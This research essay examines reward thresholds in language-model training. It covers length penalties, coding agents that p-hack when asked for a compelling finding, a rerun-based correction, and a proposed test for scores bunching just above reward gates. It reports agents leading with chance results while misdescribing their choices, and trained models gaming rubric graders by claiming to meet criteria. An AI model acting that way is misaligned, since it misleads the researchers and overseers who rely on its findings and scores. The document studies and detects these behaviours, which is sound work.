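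*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) trained two medical models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Answers of up to 2,048 tokens incurred no length penalty. Above that, the penalty rose linearly to 1 at 4,096 tokens, where training cut answers off. A correct answer with visible reasoning earned 1 before the penalty, so it earned 0.5 at 3,072 tokens and nothing at 4,096.

They also trained versions without the penalty for comparison. The table shows the lengths of the larger model's answers during the first stage of reinforcement learning. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

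| Training method | Average tokens at the start | Average tokens at the end | Answers that reached 4,096 tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 1,762 | 1,699 | 3.60% |
| DAPO without the length penalty | 1,482 | 1,154 | 0.16% |
| DAPO with the length penalty | 1,128 | 633 | 0.00% |

The model's answers stayed almost as long as before with the KL penalty, but became shorter without it, even when the reward had no length term. Someone who saw only the last row might attribute the whole reduction to the length penalty.

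The average in the last row ended far below the point where the penalty begins. Vitabile and colleagues explain that the penalty acts on the few very long answers, which would otherwise pull the average up as training continues. But the penalty seems to have done more than remove long answers. In the version without the penalty, the answers that reached 4,096 tokens contributed less than 7 tokens to the average, but the two DAPO versions ended with their averages 521 tokens apart.

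Answers between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens could account for some of that gap. But the penalty also shortened answers to questions that rarely need so much space. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, answers averaged 555 tokens without the penalty and 374 with it. Probably few of the answers from the model trained without the penalty were long enough to incur one. The penalty probably shortened answers to these questions anyway because a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so training it to avoid very long ones can make its answers shorter in general.

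If a length penalty shifts the whole distribution, the polynomial method will estimate the wrong counterfactual for measuring bunching. The version trained without the penalty is a better counterfactual. Vitabile and colleagues report averages for that version and the share of answers that hit the cap. The other two length studies report less in their main results, but these figures are still not enough to show whether answers bunch around 2,048 tokens.

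In another of their experiments, the main reward was almost out of reach because they trained the larger model only on 1,276 questions that it had failed on all five earlier attempts. Between steps 4 and 100, its average answer in training fell from 2,446 tokens to about 590, and its score on a set of three tests fell from 61.7 to 58.1 per cent. With so few correct answers to reinforce, the length penalty had the most influence on training. The full training recipe, which started with easier questions, produced answers of about the same length and a score of 64.4 per cent.

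### Asked for a compelling finding

Coding agents are language models that can read files and write and run code, and many researchers now use them to analyse data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four of these agents the results of 100 simulated trials of an employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants however they chose.

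A single test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5 per cent of these trials, but the agents led their reports with a significant result in 54 to 98 per cent of them.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Significant reports that opened by saying the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 65% |
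| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 18% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 1% |

The last two columns cover only reports that led with a significant result. A finding "fails" if, for example, the agent says it is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

If the 18 outcomes were independent, 60 per cent of the trials would contain at least one significant result by chance, even without subgroup analyses. The differences between agents seem to depend more on what each agent does with its results than on how much it searches. Opus counted the most tests but led with a significant result least often, while Luna counted the fewest and led with one almost every time. More than half of the two Claude models' reports that led with a significant result began by disclaiming it, so a reader of those reports would be less likely to be misled than the second column suggests.

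The length-limited models had changed through training, whereas the agents were responding to a request and their weights stayed fixed during the experiment. The request didn't mention 0.05, so the agents supplied that cutoff themselves, presumably because it is common in the research papers they learned from. Earlier training may also have rewarded them for striking results, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it did. In the length studies, the researchers controlled the reward and could compare models trained with different limits.

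Requests can also stop working when new models come out. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), who had told agents to adopt views for or against immigration before analysing survey data. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of the 18 agents told to oppose immigration found that it significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of the 19 told to favour it found that it significantly increased support. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. Yet GPT-6-Luna is the model that found something significant in 98 per cent of the trials with no effects.

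### Running the agent again

An economist can't send a taxpayer back to the start of the year to see what they would have done with a different income. A coding agent can repeat its work on different data as often as a researcher likes. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result:

1. Run the agent on the full data, and keep its p-value and the code for its chosen analysis.
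2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the same code on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value at least as small as the original, and the rest.
4. Give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often they choose the same analysis.

If the agent chooses the analysis on a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a share a₀ of the others, the corrected p-value is

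p × a₁/(p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

When there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of p or less in a fraction p of datasets. The numerator is therefore the chance that a dataset is favourable and the agent chooses this analysis, and the denominator is the chance that the agent chooses it at all. Their ratio is the chance of a result this strong among the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks favourable, the corrected p-value is 1.

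They applied this to data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and the data covered 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses the agent could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. On subsamples of 150 restaurants, it chose the same analysis 12.6 per cent of the time when the result was favourable and 7.2 per cent when it wasn't. Correcting for this selection raises the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the finding is no longer clearly statistically significant.

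The agent's account of its choices can be misleading. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, Luna ran the same regression for six outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it then led with unemployment support because that had "the clearest negative estimate". In the reruns, Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was at least as strong as the original as it was overall. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant.

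### Just below 0.05, or close to zero?

Where significant p-values gather depends on how an agent searches. P-hacking in small steps would leave them just below 0.05. If the agent reported the smallest of 300 independent p-values and there were no real effects, half of its reported p-values would be below 0.0023. The percentages for the four agents include every p-value below 0.05, so they fit either pattern.

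In the minimum-wage study, the p-values from almost 3,000 of Luna's reruns bunch just below 0.05. A diagram at the start of the paper, which shows p-values piling up near zero, illustrates the general problem and contains no data. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately included many subsamples where the original analysis had a p-value of 0.025 or less, so fresh data would give a different histogram. This selection is unlikely to have caused the bunching just below 0.05, though. They also ran the original analysis on the subsamples, and they attribute most of the bunching to the agents' choice of other analyses.

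The agents in this study also made the kind of choices that cause p-values to bunch at a cutoff. These choices mostly involved how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. Such analyses share most of their data, so their p-values are often similar, as in slow p-hacking. The agents chose each option at least twice as often, and in one case 12.6 times as often, when it gave the most significant result. But significance wasn't all they considered, since they used one measure, the number of full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers, 39 per cent of the time even when another gave a smaller p-value. A second AI model judged 98.5 per cent of the analyses to be methodologically sound, so someone checking them one at a time would have found little to object to.

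Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same data. It chose the same analysis in about 90 per cent of its reruns, whether or not the result was favourable, and in 97 per cent it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data made almost no difference. In the simulated trials, however, it led with a significant result 74 per cent of the time. The minimum-wage prompt asked for the most compelling statistics, while the simulated-trial prompt asked for a finding to motivate the team's next study. The blunter request may have made the problem easier for the model to notice, although the two tasks differed in other ways.

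### How well the reruns work

In the simulated trials with no effects, the replay method reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98 to 5.1 per cent. The method measures the agent's choice directly, so it doesn't need results near 0.05 and can detect an agent that always reports the smallest of hundreds of p-values. A density test at 0.05 would miss such an agent.

The replay test can miss real effects more often than a test of one outcome chosen in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues created trials in which the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79 per cent of the time, but the replay test confirmed a finding in only about half of the trials. When the effect was 9.6 points, the employment test detected it 99 per cent of the time and the replay test confirmed a finding in 88 per cent of the trials.

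The method also needs the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to count. In the trials without effects, Luna did so on 10 per cent of the favourable subsamples and 0.3 per cent of the others. For 19 of 99 analyses, Luna never chose the same analysis again in 640 reruns, so the method could give no estimate. The subsamples were a tenth the size of the full data, so the method also assumes that an agent selects in a similar way when it has much less evidence. The researchers identify matching analyses from the agents' own descriptions, so those descriptions have to be accurate.

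An easier option would be to trust the agents to correct their own p-values for the number of tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus did this for nearly all their significant findings in the trials without effects, and Luna did it for 58 per cent. But they always submitted the uncorrected p-value as their main result. Their test counts also varied a lot. In the minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests on the full data and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053 for the same finding. On the subsamples, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194.

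## How would one test a trained model for threshold hugging?

Economists rarely observe what people would have earned without a tax cutoff, but an AI developer can train the same model again without the reward gate, give both versions the same prompts and compare their scores. The proposed procedure below combines these control runs with density tests and bunching estimates.

### The procedure

1. Record the raw scores. For every output, save the exact score before the gate turns it into a pass or a fail, the scores on any separate criteria, the prompt, and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from a particular point in training). Use the same version of the grader throughout.
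2. Fix the analysis in advance. Write down the cutoff, the bin width, the window around the cutoff, the main comparison and the checkpoint it will use. One bin should start exactly at the cutoff.
3. Sample many outputs for each prompt, using the same prompts for every model.
4. Test whether the density of scores jumps at the cutoff, allowing for the similarity between outputs to the same prompt.
5. Measure the excess mass just above the cutoff, relative to a run without the gate.
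6. Repeat the measurements at other checkpoints, and in training runs with different random seeds.

Fixing the analysis in advance stops the developer from p-hacking, such as trying several windows until one shows a pile. The reference policy's scores can guide the choice of window, because they can't contain a response to the gate. Bin Tareaf (2026) posted a public analysis plan about three hours before the first run of the experiment in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which studies how language models play economic games.

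The prompts should include many that the reference policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), all eight answers earned full marks on 41 per cent of prompts. Such prompts would produce no scores near a gate at 0.70. The developer should choose the prompts using one set of outputs and run the test on fresh outputs, so that chance clusters in the first set can't affect the result.

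The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, should be the same as in training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour. In a hugging test, lowering it would change the distribution the developer wants to measure.

Repeating the test across checkpoints helps because a pile can be temporary. If training gradually raises all of a model's scores, a hump in the distribution will pass through the range just above 0.70 on its way to 0.90. A pile that stays there after the pass rate levels off is better evidence of hugging.

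### Outputs to the same prompt

Fifty answers to one prompt contain less information than single answers to fifty prompts, because an easy prompt tends to produce fifty high scores. Standard density tests assume independent observations, so they exaggerate the precision of results when many answers share a prompt. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test were three times as large when they accounted for related questions.

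*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula for the size of the problem. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1)

This factor is the design effect. With a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 outputs spread over 200 prompts have a design effect of 3.45, so they give about as much information as 2,900 independent outputs. Spreading them over 1,000 prompts lowers the design effect to 1.45 and raises the equivalent number to about 6,900. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding outputs per prompt, although each prompt still needs enough outputs to show how its scores are distributed.

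A bootstrap can account for the correlation without a formula. The developer draws prompts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt's outputs together. They recalculate the results for both models on that draw, then repeat the process several thousand times. Using the same prompts for both models also reduces noise, since the same prompts tend to be hard for both. *GYROval* warns that the usual corrected standard errors are too small with fewer than about 50 groups, so a test on 20 prompts would be unreliable however many outputs it used.

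### A worked example

Suppose the gate is at 0.70. The developer samples 10,000 outputs from a model trained with the gate and 10,000 from a control model trained without it, then sorts their scores into bins 0.02 wide.

| | Gated run | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from 0.68 to just under 0.70 | 150 | 400 |
| Outputs from 0.70 to just under 0.72 | 1,200 | 380 |
| All passing outputs | 8,000 | 3,800 |
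| Log jump at 0.70 | 2.08 | −0.05 |
| Share of passing outputs in the first bin above the gate | 15% | 10% |

The log jump, calculated from the two bins next to the gate, is about 2.1 in the gated run and close to zero in the control, so the gate clearly affected the scores. If the bonus for passing was twice the strength of the KL penalty, ideal training would produce a jump of 2.

But a higher pass rate alone could produce a jump of this size, so the jump is not evidence of hugging. Suppose the gate had raised the pass rate from 38 to 80 per cent and done nothing else. Every bin above the gate would hold 2.1 times as many outputs as in the control, and every bin below it 0.32 times as many. The bin just below the gate would hold about 129 outputs and the bin just above it 800, so the log jump would still be about 1.8.

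The gated run has 1,200 outputs just above the gate, 400 more than the higher pass rate explains. These 400 are the excess mass. They raise the first bin's share of passing outputs from 10 to 15 per cent, and only this comparison indicates hugging.

If the outputs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-percentage-point gap would run from about 3.8 to 6.2. With a design effect of 3.45, it would run from 2.7 to 7.3, which still excludes zero. Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs, so the developer needs several runs of each kind to be confident that the gate caused the gap.

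A changing mix of prompts could also produce the gap, as in the earlier example of pooled easy and hard prompts. To check for this, the developer can calculate the first bin's share for each prompt, then average the shares using the same prompt weights in both runs. This leaves out prompts that either model never passes.

### Choosing a comparison

The developer can compare the gated model with the reference policy, a control run without the gate, or runs with the gate set elsewhere. These comparisons rule out different explanations, so a thorough test would use all three.

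| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes besides the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Prompts and grader | Everything else that training did |
| Control run without the gate | Prompts, grader, starting model, other rewards and length of training | How often the model earns a reward, and how large it is |
| Run with the cutoff moved | All of these, and the form of the gate | How hard it is to pass |

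If the gate is the only reward, the reference policy is the natural comparison, because ideal training leaves the shape of its distribution above the gate unchanged. It also needs no extra training. If there are other rewards, comparing the trained model with the reference policy can't show whether the gate or another reward caused a change.

A control run without the gate can separate the gate's effect from that of the other rewards. In the earlier example where high scores were penalized, two thirds of the gated model's passing scores were below 0.80. The share would be the same in a control with that penalty and no gate, because the penalty causes the crowding in both models and the gate only makes passing more common. The control would also produce only about nine passes in 10,000 outputs, too few for a useful comparison.

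If the gate's bonus is the whole reward, removing it leaves nothing to train on. The developer could reward the score itself instead, but that encourages the control model to go well past the cutoff, which can make an ordinary gated model look as if it hugs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an example in which models learned to draw boxes around objects in images. Each box's overlap with the correct one was measured from 0 to 1. Two models earned a reward only if the overlap exceeded a cutoff, and a third learned from the overlap itself. The approximate shares of boxes in each range can be calculated from the reported results.

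| Overlap | Cutoff at 0.5 | Cutoff at 0.75 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 48% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 28% | 39% | 24% |
| Above 0.9 | 2% | 24% | 39% |

All three models drew boxes scoring above 0.5 equally often. Of those boxes, 62 per cent scored below 0.75 for the model trained with the 0.5 cutoff, compared with 19 per cent for the model trained without a cutoff. This looks like hugging, but the model may already have drawn loose boxes before training, and the cutoff did not reward tightening them once they passed. Scores from the reference policy, the model before training, would show whether training had concentrated the passing boxes nearer the cutoff. The score ranges are also too wide to show whether boxes cluster just above 0.5, and the model without a cutoff was trained with a different algorithm.

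A developer can avoid having to choose a substitute reward by moving the cutoff instead. If the developer trains models with cutoffs at 0.63, 0.70 and 0.77, any bunching caused by the cutoff should move with it. Bunching at 0.70 in all three runs would suggest another cause, such as a grader that tends to give that score.

Moving the cutoff far changes what the model learns. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a model earned a reward if its estimate of someone's preferences was close enough to the truth. When the similarity cutoff was raised from 0.85 to 0.95, the model's result on the task fell from 55 to 4, because at the higher cutoff it almost never earned the reward and had little to learn from. A lack of bunching at a very high cutoff could therefore mean that the model hardly trained at all.

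### Separating the reward from the instructions

Some prompts state the cutoff, for example by telling the model that answers need at least 70 marks. The model may then respond to the instruction even if it has learned nothing from the reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a control that separates the effect of the instruction from what the model learned from the reward.

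Researchers trained a model to answer factual questions or say that it didn't know. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold t of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90. A correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t, and saying "I don't know" earned zero, so the model did best to answer only when its chance of being right was above t. A control model saw the same thresholds in its prompts, but its reward was always calculated with t = 0.75.

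Terven and colleagues then tested both models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which neither had been trained on. Raising the threshold reduced the share of questions answered by 2.03 percentage points in the main model and 2.23 in the control. The wording of the prompt, rather than the reward, could therefore account for the whole response.

The experiment also shows why several training runs are necessary. Tying the reward to the stated threshold improved the model's average score with two random seeds and lowered it with the third, so a developer who trained each model once could have concluded either that it helped or that it hurt. To test a reward gate in the same way, a developer would state different pass marks in the prompts while keeping the real gate at 0.70. If the pile of scores moved with the stated marks, the model would be responding to the instructions.

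Bin Tareaf's experiment tested more directly whether a model's threshold moves with the incentive. Twelve models played a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, a player who rejects an offer gets nothing. In one version, that player got 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more points than accepting it.

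Each model received the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each in both versions. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, only one model rejected the offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never showed a clear threshold. One of those three accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

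The overall rejection rate can't distinguish these cases, because a model that rejects almost everything may seem to respond well to the new payoff even if it would reject just as much without it. The pass rate at a reward threshold has the same weakness, so the test uses the whole distribution and checks whether any bunching moves with the threshold.

Bin Tareaf used fixed offers because the offers the models made themselves had left a gap in the data. Offers between 30 and 40 points best separate a response to the new payoff from the common human habit of rejecting low offers, but seven of the nine models never faced one in the original design. A hugging test with no scores near the gate would be just as uninformative. These models were responding to payoffs described in their instructions, whereas a hugging test measures what training has changed.

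### Grading the same outputs again

A cluster of scores just above a reward threshold could come from answers that improved until they were good enough, or from answers that exploit mistakes in the grader. Independent grading can separate the two, much as economists use a firm's other costs to tell real research from spending relabelled as research.

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to two models trained on science questions. The first was initially trained on complete answers from a larger model that had been told to maximise its rubric score. After reinforcement learning, its answers often included false claims that they met the criteria. The grader gave full marks to one answer that included the line "The response meets the rubric criteria" but lacked the derivation the question had asked for.

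The researchers searched 4,096 of this model's answers and found such claims in about three quarters. They had the same grader mark all 4,096 again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The second model had first learned from the larger model's word probabilities on its own answers, and its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

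The small drop for the second model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the keyword search would have missed other kinds of grader error. It found suspicious claims in only 1.7 per cent of the model's answers, and the rest kept their original marks. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by having a different grader, GPT-4o-mini, check every answer in a smaller test set, where the second training method still scored higher.

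To test for hugging, the developer should have a new grader score the original outputs near the cutoff, either all of them or a random sample. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two graders but used newly generated answers for the second, and notes that the comparison therefore couldn't isolate the effect of the grader. The new grader shouldn't know the original score or which model wrote the answer.

Suppose a second grader gives the control's outputs between 0.70 and 0.72 an average of 0.66. A drop from the original scores is normal, since some of these outputs reached the bin because the first grader scored them too high. If the gated model's outputs in the same bin also average 0.66, they are about as good as the control's, and the additional passes look real. If they average 0.52, the gated model probably relies more on the first grader's mistakes.

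Graders often make mistakes in the model's favour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that a weak grader wrongly accepted 10.3 per cent of medical rubric items and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. During training with a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited by mistake rose from 39 to 65 per cent.

Regrading at several checkpoints helps distinguish exploitation from a difference in strictness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps with the original grader and a stronger one. If one grader is always stricter by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to exploit the original grader.

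The second grader can be wrong too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models and counted a criterion as met only if all three judged it met. The researchers still treated the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth, because its members agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another. People should check a sample of the grades. When Terven and colleagues had someone review 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT, 40 that automatic matching had marked wrong were correct.

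A faulty rubric is harder to detect, because every grader who uses it makes the same mistake. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a strong grader avoided the weak grader's growing errors, but graders who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the original model's on 78 per cent of prompts.

### Reading the results

A jump, a pile and a low score from a second grader can occur in different combinations.

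| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The density jumps at the gate, and the first bin holds the same share of passes as in the control and the reference policy | The gate raised the pass rate | Whether the passing answers are good |
| The density jumps, and the first bin holds a larger share than in the control | Scores hug the cutoff | Whether the model improved its answers or exploited the grader |
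| The first bin holds a larger share than in the reference policy, but the same share as in the control | Other rewards crowd the passing scores near the gate | Whether more training would change this |
| The pile stays at 0.70 when the gate moves | The grader favours that score | Whether the gate adds to the pile |
| The density doesn't jump, but the scores are higher than in the control | Training with the gate raised scores generally | Whether the answers improved |
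| The second grader's scores fall behind as training continues | The model increasingly exploits the first grader | Whether the gate or another reward encouraged this |

None of these results shows that a model knows where the cutoff is or intends to do as little as possible.

Threshold hugging can be harmless. A developer may want scores just above the cutoff if answers there are good enough and improving them further would make them too long. Hugging is a problem if the developer hoped the cutoff would encourage the best possible answers, or if independent grading shows that answers that narrowly passed should have failed.

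### Whole marks and several gates

AI graders often use far fewer values than their scale allows. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to mark answers from 0 to 100. Each used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible marks, and between 75 and almost 100 per cent of the marks were multiples of five. A gate at 70 would therefore be at one of the marks these graders tend to give.

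Changing the scale may not help. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a grader using a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of cases. Even after they converted the marks to a common scale, most differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those the same answers had received on a scale from 0 to 5.

With a control run, the developer can allow for the grader's favourite numbers by comparing how often each score occurs in the two runs. Suppose the control has 600 outputs at 65, 1,300 at 70 and 500 at 75, while a model trained with a gate at 70 has 190, 2,730 and 1,050. Scores of 70 and 75 have both become 2.1 times as common, so the gate has raised the pass rate, and the rest of the pile at 70 comes from the grader's preference for that number. If 70 had become three times as common and 75 only 1.5 times, that would suggest threshold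 hugging.

Without a control, the developer can use Frandsen's test, but has to decide how much curvature to allow. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) instead tests whether the distribution has the same shape on both sides of the cutoff. This test is a poor fit for a model's scores, which may be lopsided around 0.70 even without a gate.

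Gondara and colleagues note that averaging repeated grades, or weighting each possible mark by the grader's probability of giving it, would make scores almost continuous. This is useful if training applied the gate to such averages. If training used single whole marks, the reward jumped from one mark to the next, and averaging afterwards would blur the jump.

If an answer must reach a cutoff on each of several scores, the developer can use Crippa's method, which tests each score among the outputs that pass all the other cutoffs. The developer can also check for hugging in these outputs by comparing the share just above each cutoff with the control's share.

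Some gates, including the one in the first section's rubric reward, combine scores in more complicated ways. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) presents a test for boundaries of almost any shape. The test takes a fixed number of observations closest to the boundary and checks whether about half are on each side. It then repeats the check within groups of neighbouring observations, because a surplus of passes along one part of the boundary could cancel a shortage along another.

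The method assumes that scores can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so it works better with averaged scores than with whole marks. Bugni and colleagues have no automatic rule for choosing how many observations to use, so they report results for several numbers. A developer who has a control run can compare each group's split with the control's split as well as with an even split.
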